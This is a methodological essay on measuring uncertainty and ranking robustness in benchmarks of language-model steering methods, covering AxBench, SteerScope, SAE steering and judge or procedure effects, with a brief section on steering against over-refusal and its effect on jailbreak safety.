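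Averaging each concept's outputs before comparing the methods solves the problem, because the analysis then has one number per concept. Extra outputs still help by making each average less noisy.

### Intervals and sample size

For a large number of concepts, the 95% interval is the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With few concepts, s is itself a poor estimate, and the multiplier comes from the t distribution instead. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5:

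| Concepts | Standard error | Multiplier | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.022 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 1.98 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.289 | 4.30 | 1.2 |

The steering score runs only from 0 to 2, so a margin of 1.2 rules out very little.

The test would still miss a true gap equal to the margin about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 0.06 with 500 concepts and 0.14 with 100.

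The assumed standard deviation of 0.5 is realistic. The intervals that Gröger and colleagues report imply a standard deviation of 0.29 for the LoRA against the shift adapter, and 0.42 to 0.46 for the shift adapter against vectors computed without training. The first figure is probably lower because the two methods behave alike and both scores are averages over three seeds. Outside steering, *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, using 100 questions and a 0-to-2 scale. The paper's own system led by 0.226 in completeness (interval 0.115 to 0.344) and by 0.060 in correctness (interval −0.080 to 0.200). Those widths imply standard deviations of roughly 0.55 to 0.7, even though each system answered every question three times.

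A bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. The experimenter draws C concepts at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and recomputes the average difference. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Each draw must keep together all of a concept's outputs and both methods' scores on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

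With 500 concepts, the bootstrap and the formula give nearly the same interval for an average. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities with no simple formula, such as a harmonic mean of averaged subscores or a method's rank. With only three concepts, however, the bootstrap interval will usually be far too narrow, because there are only ten different resamples and their averages all fall within the range of the three observed differences.

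### The gaps in AxBench's table

Wu and colleagues used a paired t-test to compare methods at detecting concepts, but reported average steering scores without intervals. Over the four sites, prompting averaged 0.894, LoReFT 0.741, LoRA 0.615, ReFT-r1 0.543, DiffMean 0.239 and SAE steering 0.165. SAE-A, the version that picks its SAE direction by detection score, averaged 0.157. The table shows each method's lead over the next.

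| Gap | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting over LoReFT | −0.003 | +0.009 | +0.298 | +0.308 | +0.153 |
| LoReFT over LoRA | +0.064 | +0.081 | +0.175 | +0.184 | +0.126 |
| LoRA over ReFT-r1 | +0.004 | +0.132 | −0.028 | +0.179 | +0.072 |
| ReFT-r1 over DiffMean | +0.336 | +0.331 | +0.308 | +0.243 | +0.304 |
| DiffMean over SAE | +0.120 | +0.027 | +0.131 | +0.018 | +0.074 |
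| SAE over SAE-A | +0.011 | +0.019 | +0.005 | −0.003 | +0.008 |

If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin is 0.044 at one site and about 0.022 for the average of all four sites. ReFT-r1 leads DiffMean by more than five times the margin at every site, and LoReFT's lead over LoRA also exceeds the margin at every site.

Prompting's average lead over LoReFT is seven times the margin, but it comes entirely from the larger model. On Gemma-2-2B, the two are tied. The interval around the average applies to new concepts on these two models but not to a third model, since the benchmark has only two models to generalize from. LoRA's lead over ReFT-r1 also varies widely between sites, and at one site ReFT-r1 scored slightly higher.

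DiffMean scores clearly higher than SAE steering at the earlier layer of each model. At the later layers, its leads of 0.027 and 0.018 are within the assumed margin. Jørgensen and Hansen dispute the low ranking of SAEs because of the procedure used, an objection that this kind of interval cannot address.

The average gap of 0.008 between SAE and SAE-A is too small to rank them. It would exceed its margin of error only if the standard deviation of the differences were below about 0.18. LoReFT leads prompting by only 0.003 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it would take about 107,000 concepts to shrink the margin of error to 0.003.

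A result within the margin does not prove that two methods are equal. To support a claim of equality, the experimenter decides in advance how large a gap would matter, then checks whether the interval excludes anything larger. For LoReFT and prompting at that site, the interval runs from about −0.04 to +0.05, which supports the claim that they differ by no more than 0.05 if the experimenter chose 0.05 before seeing the scores.

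### Many comparisons and uncertain ranks

Eleven methods in AxBench's table ran on all 500 concepts, which makes 55 pairs at each site. If all eleven were equally good and we tested every pair at the 5% level, we would expect two or three pairs to differ "significantly" by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 55 pairs, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 3.32, and the margin at one site rises from 0.044 to 0.074. Holm's version tests the strongest result at 5%/55, the next at 5%/54 and so on, stopping at the first result that isn't significant. It gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. Researchers who plan to compare one new method with ten rivals need to correct for only ten tests, which gives a margin of 0.063, but they have to choose those comparisons before they see the results.

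The corrected comparisons also give each method a range of plausible ranks. Its best rank is one more than the number of methods that clearly beat it, and its worst is the total number of methods minus the number it clearly beats. For layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, with the margin of 0.074:

| Method | Steering score | Published order | Rank interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 1 | 1 to 4 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 2 | 1 to 4 |
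| LoRA | 0.637 | 3 | 1 to 4 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 4 | 1 to 4 |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 5 | 5 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 6 | 6 to 9 |
| SAE-A | 0.166 | 7 | 6 to 10 |
| LAT | 0.117 | 8 | 6 to 11 |
| PCA | 0.107 | 9 | 6 to 11 |
| Linear probe | 0.095 | 10 | 7 to 11 |
| Supervised steering vector | 0.072 | 11 | 8 to 11 |

(The table leaves out SFT, which ran on only 20 concepts.)

The top four methods form one tier, and DiffMean is alone in the tier below. The bottom six can't be cleanly divided into tiers, because SAE steering clearly scores higher than the linear probe but neither clearly differs from LAT. Any boundary among these six would be arbitrary, so intervals describe them better than tiers do.

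These rank intervals depend on the assumed standard deviation of 0.5. Two low-scoring methods often both score 0 on a concept, so the difference between them varies less, and the true intervals near the bottom of the ranking are probably narrower. Anyone with the concept-level scores could avoid this assumption by bootstrapping and re-ranking all the methods in each resample.

### Win rates and ties at zero

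Wu and colleagues also report each method's win rate against SAE steering, which is the share of concepts on which it scored higher, with a tie counting as half a win. Averaged over the sites, it was 94.5% for prompting, 89.0% for LoReFT, 81.8% for ReFT-r1 and 58.7% for DiffMean. (Their text gives 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for DiffMean, but the averages in the table match its own site-by-site figures.)

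A win rate ignores the size of each win, so a few concepts with extreme scores cannot dominate it. But it can hide large differences when both methods fail on most concepts. If a share t of the concepts are ties and a method wins a share p of the rest, its win rate is

50% + (1 − t)(p − 50%)

With 64% ties, a method that wins three-quarters of the decided concepts has a win rate of only 59%.

AxBench has a site with about that many ties. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, the supervised steering vector averaged 0.001. The lowest nonzero score an output can get is 1, so at most three of the vector's 2,500 outputs scored above zero. Yet its win rate against SAE steering was 32.0%. Nearly all of that is half-credit for ties at zero, so SAE steering also scored zero on all five held-out outputs for about 64% of concepts. This cannot be inferred from SAE steering's average of 0.151.

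Gröger and colleagues report that a DiffMean vector at layer 20 scored above zero on 90 of 500 concepts, compared with 446 for the LoRA. The vector can at best tie on the other 410 concepts, so its win rate against any rival cannot exceed 59% when a tie counts as half a win.

Reporting wins, ties and losses separately avoids the problem, and Xenos and colleagues do this for their human ratings of AxBench outputs. A sign test then leaves out tied concepts and divides wins minus losses by the square root of wins plus losses. With 120 wins, 80 losses and 300 ties, the win rate is only 54% when each tie counts as half a win, but the test statistic is 40/√200 ≈ 2.8, above the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

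The published win rates add some evidence on DiffMean's two small leads. With 500 concepts, the 95% margin on a win rate near 50% is at most 4.4 points, and ties make it smaller. DiffMean's win rate of 55.2% against SAE steering at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B is more than that margin above 50%, so DiffMean probably wins more often there, even though the 0.027 score gap looked inconclusive. Its win rate of 52.2% at layer 31 of the larger model would be outside the margin only if more than about three-quarters of the concepts were ties.

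A win rate is less certain when it comes from a small sample. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, SFT and prompting both have a win rate of 90.0%. The 95% interval for prompting is about 87% to 93%. SFT's win rate is equivalent to 18 wins in 20 concepts, so its interval is wider, from 70% to 97%.

### The intervals in SteerScope

SteerScope, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, covers 23 methods on the two Gemma-2 models. Methods that edit a single layer do so at layer 20. The benchmark's 15 metrics measure how strongly the concept appears, eleven kinds of side effect, how well steering carries over to other languages, and how much each method depends on its training data. Tests that need little compute use all 500 AxBench concepts, while those that need more use the same fixed set of 50. SFT is again tested on only 20.

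The main result is that every activation method that made the model express the concept more strongly than prompting also caused more side effects on average. One of these methods is A-PSR, which Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained to imitate the changes that a steering prompt makes inside the model.

The 95% intervals come from 5,000 resamples of the concepts. Each resample used the same concepts at every steering factor, and the combined side-effect score was recomputed each time. The intervals leave out judge noise and, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, variation from training seeds and from generating the text again.

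These omissions matter most for noise that all the concepts share, because noise that differs between concepts spreads out their scores and so already widens the bootstrap interval.

Each interval also describes one method at one factor. Comparing two methods by their separate intervals would ignore the pairing, and the paired difference can be clear even when the intervals overlap. The 23 methods form 253 possible pairs, and correcting for all of them would raise the Bonferroni margin for 500 concepts to 0.083 under the same assumed spread.

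Another interval in SteerScope is extremely narrow for a different reason. To check whether the main result depended on weighting the eleven side effects equally, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights. On Gemma-2-2B, no method beat prompting on both concept and side effects in 99.83% of draws, with an interval from 99.83% to 99.84%. They note that the interval covers only the error from drawing a finite number of weight sets. Every draw uses the same 500 or 50 concepts, so the interval does not show how often the result would hold with new concepts.

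SteerScope isolates one source of training variation, the choice of training examples. For 50 concepts, Yang and colleagues trained each method on five different subsets of 24 examples, kept the training seed fixed, and had the model always pick its most probable next token. They calculated the standard deviation of the steering gain across the five subsets for each concept, then averaged the standard deviations over the concepts. This average shows how much an individual concept's result depends on its examples, but not whether a subset shifts all the concepts together.

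SteerScope reports some of its other results to more decimal places than the data can support. On Gemma-2-2B, the share of the steering gain that survived in other languages was 0.5745 for HyperSteer, 0.5732 for RePS and 0.5731 for the supervised steering vector. Each figure comes from 50 concepts, and the table includes no intervals for them, so the three methods should count as tied.

### A lead of 0.010

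*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) shows how much evidence a very small lead would need. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas steer a model's feedback on C++ programs towards one of six cognitive levels, such as "Analyze" or "Evaluate". Their method adjusts SAE features of the model's attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. The closest rival makes the same kind of adjustment directly to the queries, without an SAE.

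One paper adapted AxBench's three ratings and reports that its method scored highest on five of the six levels. The scores were 1.399 and 1.389 for "Evaluate", and 1.381 and 1.379 for "Analyze". The table gives no intervals, seeds or number of outputs.

These leads are hard to support with the test data. The full dataset has 3,000 items on ten programming topics, and the test set is a 30% split by topic, or about 900 items from three topics. If the paired differences had a standard deviation of 0.5 and all 900 items were independent, the margin of error would be 0.033, three times the larger lead. But the items are not independent, because each programming question appears with one correct answer and four faulty ones. Counting by question instead, with about 180 questions, gives a margin of 0.07. A claim about programming topics in general would rest on a sample of only three topics.

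Under the same assumption, a margin of 0.010 requires about 9,600 independent items, and an 80% chance of detecting it requires about 19,600. The scores are harmonic means of averaged subscores, so no item has its own difference to put into the formula. A bootstrap would have to resample the questions, then average the three subscores and compute both harmonic means again for each resample.

The evidence for the method is stronger than either lead suggests. It beat the version without an SAE on all six levels, by 0.002 to 0.112. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce a sweep in either direction one time in 32, as with RePS's six wins over standard training. But they aren't independent, because the levels share the same test programs, judge and trained SAEs. A paired interval for the average lead over all six levels, with several training runs and more topics, would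 be much more useful than trying to confirm the 0.010 lead.

### Statistical guidance and its disagreements

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a widely cited guide, recommends reporting a standard error for every score, clustered where questions come in related groups. For comparisons between models, it recommends reporting the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. It also suggests drawing several answers per question to reduce noise. Khoeurn and colleagues followed its advice on pairing. The intervals around their correctness results included zero, so they did not claim an improvement. The apparent improvement changed sign when a different model wrote the answers.

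*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also supports pairing but shows that it is not always enough. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing alone leaves a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to 1 or 2 points.

The two papers differ on leaderboards. The guide encourages an error bar on each model's score, while *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* argues that one bar per model cannot in general support comparisons, because the uncertainty of a gap depends on which two models are compared. For example, the results of Gröger and colleagues imply a standard deviation of 0.29 for one pair and up to 0.46 for others. Some leaderboards avoid this problem by comparing every model with a single reference, as AxBench's win rates do with SAE steering, but this discards information about how the other methods compare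 with each other. An error bar on each method's score is still useful for judging how the method would score on new concepts, so a paper can reasonably give error bars for both scores and gaps.

The guide advises against changing the sampling temperature to reduce variance, since that changes the behaviour under test. SteerScope changed the temperature in its training-subset experiment to isolate one source of variation. That use is defensible, but the resulting figures describe the method only at that temperature.

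Whether to correct for multiple tests is less settled. In a separate experiment on similarities between models, Gröger and colleagues tested each of 91 pairs without correcting for the number of tests. This is reasonable when each pair is a separate question, but an author who searches the results for a winner needs the correction.

A small sample calls for at least the t distribution, which still assumes that the differences are roughly normal. Three concepts are too few to check that assumption, and plotting all three differences is less misleading than reporting any interval. *evalci* notes that by 2020, researchers had found many standard language test sets too small to detect the improvements that papers claimed.

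Comparing two replicate runs of one steering method is a simple way to check a significance test at any sample size, because the true difference is zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* does the equivalent with two samples from the same model. If such comparisons produce "significant" differences much more often than 5% of the time, the intervals are too narrow, perhaps because they leave out noise that all the concepts share.

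### What a paper should report

- The number of concepts, instructions per concept, training seeds and gradings for each method, with any method tested on fewer concepts marked in the table.
- For each main comparison, the average paired difference and its 95% interval, along with the unit used to compute it.
- The number of comparisons, which of them were planned, and the correction applied.
- Wins, ties and losses, with ties at zero counted separately.
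- Rank intervals wherever a table puts methods in order.
- The benchmark average for every seed, and a statement of which sources of variation the intervals leave out.
- A file with every method's score on every concept, so that readers can run comparisons the authors did not.

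## When a change of procedure changes the ranking

Rerunning a benchmark with new seeds keeps the rest of the procedure fixed, including the concept list, output length, judge and scoring formula. Two methods can rank in the same order in every rerun and still swap places when the experimenter changes one of these choices.

Like a judge's bias, a choice of procedure can shift the gap between two methods by the same amount in every run. Suppose method A leads method B by 0.03 on average over all the reasonable ways to run the benchmark, but one procedure adds 0.08 to that lead and another subtracts 0.08. The measured gaps are then 0.11 and −0.05. The standard deviation of the gap in one run was estimated earlier as 0.013, so these gaps are about eight and four standard deviations from zero. Running more seeds would make both results look more certain, even though they conflict. A judge's bias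 is a mistake, but this shift may not be, because someone who wants short answers and someone who wants long ones may be right to prefer different methods.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

AxBench concluded in 2025 that SAEs "are not competitive", either at detecting concepts or at steering towards them. Wu and colleagues attributed the poor result at least partly to the concept descriptions, which came from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features (the directions in an SAE's dictionary). If a feature makes a model talk about sport but its description mentions punctuation, steering with the feature works but still scores 0.

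They tried to correct for this with SAE-A, which picks features by how well they detect the concept instead of by their descriptions. This raised the average detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen reported that SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all. They started from posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag if this share passed a threshold. They scored each pairing of a feature and a tag with a calibrated F1 score:

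F = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN), where w = [(1 − π₀)/π₀] × [π/(1 − π)]

TP is the number of posts that have the tag and are predicted to have it, FP is the number of false alarms, and FN is the number of misses. π is the share of posts with the tag, and Jørgensen and Hansen set π₀ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, w is about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. The score therefore favours features that are rarely active outside their topic.

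They then dropped tags with too few posts and features with a low "output score", a proxy from Arad and colleagues (2025) for how well a feature steers. They kept the 50 best of the remaining pairs. On several forums, steering with these features scored about as well as AxBench's LoRA, which scored 0.602 and 0.580 on Gemma-2-9B. Those forums therefore reached roughly 0.6, three to four times what SAE steering scored in AxBench. Prompting still did better. The method also did not work well on Llama-3.1-8B, where they used a different set of SAEs.

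The two papers differ in many ways at once:

| Choice | AxBench | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 500 per site, sampled from a catalogue | Up to 50 per forum, chosen for their match to a tag |
| Concept labels | Descriptions by language models | Tags by forum users |
| SAE sparsity | More features active per token | About 10 active per token |
| Edit | Adds the feature's direction | Clamps the feature's activation to a set value |
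| Choice of strength | 14 factors, 5 instructions | 20 strengths, 15 instructions |
| Test instructions | Alpaca-Eval | Alpaca-Eval |
| Judge prompts | AxBench's | AxBench's |
| Layers of Gemma-2-9B | 20 and 31 | 17 and 32 |

A control run rules out most of these differences as the explanation. Jørgensen and Hansen ran 100 random features, with their Neuronpedia descriptions, through the new steering and scoring procedure and got results close to AxBench's. The new edit, strengths and layers therefore had little effect by themselves. Clamping, if anything, lowered scores. When Wu and colleagues tried it in AxBench, the average score for SAE steering fell from 0.165 to 0.088, which moved it from above LAT to about level with PCA and the linear probe. Sparsity also made little difference in the later paper's own tests.

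The remaining explanations for the improvement are the features and the labels. In another test, Jørgensen and Hansen kept the Neuronpedia descriptions but used the features their pipeline had selected. These steered better than random features, so selection explains part of the improvement. The tags probably explain much of the rest, and some of their effect is unrelated to SAEs, because prompting also scored higher with the tags. Jørgensen and Hansen reply that SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting on the concept rating, which simpler wording alone would not explain. This is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, because ratings stop at 2, and easier concepts can also narrow the gap by leaving the better method no room to improve.

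Both SAE-A and the new pipeline choose features by when they are active, but only the new pipeline improved steering. One likely reason is that SAE-A needed a feature for every concept on AxBench's list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could discard any tag without a good match. They kept at most 550 pairs per layer, from an SAE with about 131,000 features. The two results can both be correct, because AxBench's applies to someone who picks a feature from a catalogue and trusts its description, while the later one applies to someone who is free to choose topics that the SAE represents well.

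Steering one particular concept with an SAE is harder, because the SAE may have no suitable feature for it. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, left SAEs out of its comparison of steering methods partly because earlier work had often failed to find clean features for important concepts such as refusal.

Other research on selecting features is not yet consistent. Arad and colleagues proposed the output score for choosing features to steer with, but adding it to the pipeline brought only a modest improvement. Wang and colleagues (2025) found that more interpretable features tend to steer better, most clearly in very sparse SAEs, while Jørgensen and Hansen found that less sparse SAEs worked about as well.

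The claim that SAEs match LoRA has less support than the claim that they can steer well, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts and nobody trained a LoRA on the forum tags. Prompting gained from the simpler labels, so LoRA and DiffMean might too. Training all three on the same tags and grading every output together would test the new ranking directly.

### Output length, decoding and factor ranges

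AxBench stops every reply at 128 tokens. In the RePS paper, Wu and colleagues suspected that this limit led to underestimates of prompting's performance, so they prompted models from two Gemma families to express the three tuning concepts and varied the maximum length. Scores rose with length for almost all the models, and the average score peaked at 768 tokens. They adopted that limit for Gemma-3 but kept 128 for Gemma-2 to keep the Gemma-2 scores comparable with AxBench's.

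The length experiment covered only prompting, so it doesn't show whether longer outputs change the ranking of methods. An invented example shows how they could. A 768-token reply is divided into six stretches of 128 tokens, and it counts as a success if it mentions the concept at least once and never becomes incoherent. Method A mentions the concept in half of all stretches and never becomes incoherent. Method B mentions it in 90% of stretches but has a 5% chance of becoming incoherent in each.

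| Method | Success at 128 tokens | Success at 768 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 98% |
| B | 86% | 74% |

B wins at 128 tokens and A wins at 768, and each result would repeat with any number of seeds.

The change of limit also complicates comparisons between model generations. Prompting scored 1.075 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, 0.183 above the RePS vector, and 1.486 on Gemma-3-12B, 0.256 above it. The newer model wrote replies up to six times as long and was tested on fewer concepts, and its steering vectors were trained on revised data. Any of these differences could have affected prompting's lead.

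Sampling temperature can change the ranking for similar reasons. The RePS experiments generate all text at a temperature of 1.0, so the model occasionally samples unlikely tokens. If the model recovers from such a token under one steering method but not under another, a lower temperature will help the second method more.

The range of steering factors can also change which method ranks higher, because a method whose best factor lies outside the range will score badly in every run. Wu and colleagues found that the range affected performance in the RePS experiments, so they set it separately for different models and methods. They used factors from 2 to 50 for steering vectors on Gemma-2 and from 20 to 400 on Gemma-3, but 0.2 to 5 for LoRA and LoReFT. Using the same range for steering vectors as for LoRA and LoReFT would have been unfair. If a method scores best at either end of its range, the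 range is probably too narrow.

### Judges and evaluation code

In *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?*, Hossain, Salvador and Karmaker (2026) found that changing the judge could reverse an order that had looked stable. They asked 20 language models to fill in missing sentences in stories and articles, and GPT-4.1-mini rated the results from 1 to 5. When they repeated the generation with five seeds on a tenth of the benchmark, average scores had standard deviations of only 0.012 to 0.044. They then had Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite re-rate two pairs of models. The gap in one pair was nearly identical under both judges, but the order of the other pair reversed.

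The reversed pair had been almost tied under the first judge, with Mistral-Nemo at 3.907 and Olmo-2-13B at 3.894, a gap of 0.013. The models in the stable pair were 0.225 apart. This case is therefore a reason for caution about small gaps, but not a reason to expect that changing the judge would reverse a large one.

The steering studies described earlier are consistent with this. Jafari and colleagues' ranking of methods held across judges, as did the main improvement that Pan and colleagues reported, but some closer rankings in the Pan study did not. Jørgensen and Hansen also ran a small trial with Danish undergraduates, who were somewhat more generous than GPT-4o mini on some ratings. The trial showed no clear sign that the judge favoured particular steering methods, but it was too small to rule this out.

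Changes to evaluation code can reorder systems even when no judge is involved. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, tested three open models on five benchmarks related to safety and bias, varying the prompt template, the sampling settings, the number of worked examples and the way the code scored an answer. Four of the benchmarks had 48 combinations of settings each. On XSTest, which measures how often models refuse harmless requests, all six possible orders of the three models appeared, one of them only with sampling at a temperature of 0.7. Each score from random sampling was an average over five seeds, so averaging over seeds had not removed the disagreement.

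The scoring rule had a large effect on how models ranked on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The code either extracted an answer from the model's text or compared the probabilities it assigned to the listed answers. All 12 combinations that used probabilities gave the same order of models, but the 36 that used extracted answers gave four different orders. Anyone who tested only the probability rule would have concluded that the ranking was stable.

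Li and colleagues also ran one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through three popular evaluation packages with nominally identical settings. Its scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ, a test of social bias. The packages used the same name for different measurements. For instance, one compared the probabilities of full answers, while another compared those of the letters A to D. Bugs can also change results. The team reran the whole study after a code audit found eight problems, and most of the change in their results came from fixing one that had cut prompts short.

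These results show that reversals can happen, but they don't establish how common reversals are in practice. Li and colleagues chose the settings by hand, and with about 295 questions per benchmark, some reversals between models with similar scores could be due to chance. Steering code also involves hidden choices, such as which tokens to edit and whether to average the subscores before or after taking the harmonic mean.

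### Baselines copied from earlier papers

Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper saves compute, but it means comparing methods that were scored under two different procedures. The main table of the RePS paper includes some baseline scores copied from AxBench, including one for LoReFT with standard training. Wu and colleagues also trained their own LoReFT with the standard objective, so the table has two LoReFT baselines for the same comparison.

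| Site | Standard LoReFT, copied | Standard LoReFT, rerun | LoReFT with RePS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | 0.701 | 0.768 | 0.758 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.722 | 0.790 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 0.777 | 0.722 | 0.757 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 0.764 | 0.725 | 0.759 |

The choice of baseline changes the winner at three of the four sites. Against the copied scores, RePS wins on the smaller model and loses on the larger one. Against the rerun scores, it loses only at the first site. Some of the gaps between RePS and the baseline are small enough to be noise, but the copied and rerun baselines differ by 0.04 to 0.07, as much as many of the improvements that steering papers report. The rerun is the better baseline for judging the training objective because it had the same search budget and settings grid as RePS, although that grid may have lowered LoReFT's scores on the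 larger model.

The paper's prompting scores for Gemma-2 also match AxBench's to three decimals at all four sites, which a fresh run with random sampling would almost never produce. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the RePS vector leads prompting by 0.058, but relying on that lead means assuming that the judge had not changed since AxBench used it. The assumption may well be sound, since the two prompting scores in Wizwand's table nearly agree. Regenerating and regrading the prompting outputs would have taken very little compute compared with training the vectors.

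### Adding a criterion

A method can also lose its lead when a benchmark adds a measure of something it didn't cover before. Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They also measured whether the steered models kept their general abilities and still refused harmful requests, including ones with a "jailbreak" (text designed to get around a model's safeguards).

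All the methods in the table were trained or designed to preserve refusals of harmful requests. The figures are changes from the unsteered Llama-3B model, on scales from 0 to 1. Safety is one minus the harmfulness score from a separate model trained to detect harmful content.

| Method | Compliance with harmless requests | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety on harmful requests | Safety with a jailbreak |
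|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffMean | +0.32 | +0.01 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Linear probe | +0.29 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.28 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.11 |
| Partial orthogonalization | +0.28 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| Supervised steering vector | +0.16 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.09 |

DiffMean ranks first on compliance alone. Partial orthogonalization, which removes any part of the steering direction that overlaps with refusing harmful requests, scores 0.04 lower on compliance but preserves safety on ordinary harmful requests. Most developers would probably prefer it. But every method made the model easier to jailbreak, so a developer who requires safety under attack would reject all five.

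Considering general ability changes which method to choose on Qwen-7B. The supervised steering vector held up best against jailbreaks, where its safety score fell by only 0.05, and it tied for the best result on ordinary harmful requests. But it lowered the model's MMLU accuracy by 0.29 and made its text far less fluent.

Whether RePS or standard training scores higher also depends on the task. On Gemma-2, RePS vectors scored higher at all four sites when used to add a concept. Wu and colleagues also used the vectors in reverse to suppress concepts that the prompt asked for, and replaced the concept subscore c with 2 − c when scoring the results. For suppression, standard training scored higher at all four Gemma-2 sites, by 0.006 to 0.054, but RePS scored higher on the two Gemma-3 models, by 0.091 and 0.123.

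Averaging all the criteria into one number would hide these differences and make the ranking depend on the weights. When a criterion is a requirement, such as continuing to refuse harmful requests, a limit is easier to defend than an average. The experimenter sets the largest acceptable loss on that criterion in advance, drops the methods that exceed it and ranks the rest on the main score.

### A robustness procedure

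A robustness check repeats the comparison under several reasonable procedures to find out which results depend on a particular choice.

1. **List the choices before seeing any results.** For a steering benchmark, these include the source of the concepts, the output length, the temperature, the factor range, the judge, the scoring formula and any added criteria. Each needs at least one alternative that a competent researcher might have used.
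2. **Change one choice at a time.** Seven choices with one alternative each require eight procedures, including the original, while testing every combination would require 128. A subset of 100 concepts keeps the cost down.
3. **Run and grade all the methods together.** Every method should get the same concepts, instructions, code and judge version, with no copied scores. A new length or temperature requires new text, but a new judge or formula can use stored outputs.
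4. **Repeat any selection that depends on the changed choice.** A new judge may prefer a different steering factor. For 100 concepts, regrading only the final outputs takes 1,500 calls per method, and choosing the factor again takes another 21,000. The total would cost about $3 at AxBench's prices.
5. **Test the change in the gap.** For each concept, subtract the methods' difference under one procedure from their difference under the other, then compute a paired interval for the average. If these values have a standard deviation of 0.5, the margin for 100 concepts is 0.10. A gap that moves from +0.04 to −0.03 has then changed by less than the margin and is better described as a tie under both procedures.
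6. **Report the result for each pair of methods.** Li and colleagues use the share of procedures that go against the majority, min(N₊, N₋)/N, where N₊ and N₋ count the procedures in which each method leads and N is the total. If A leads in six of eight procedures and B in two, the share is 25%. The report should name the two procedures that favour B, because a reader who needs long outputs will care which choice caused the reversal.

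Changing one procedural choice at a time can miss effects that appear only in combination. Output length and steering factor are an obvious pair to test together, because a factor that works for 128 tokens may make a 768-token reply break down. If method A leads method B under every procedure but the order of B and method C varies, the experimenter can report that A beats B and leave B and C unranked.
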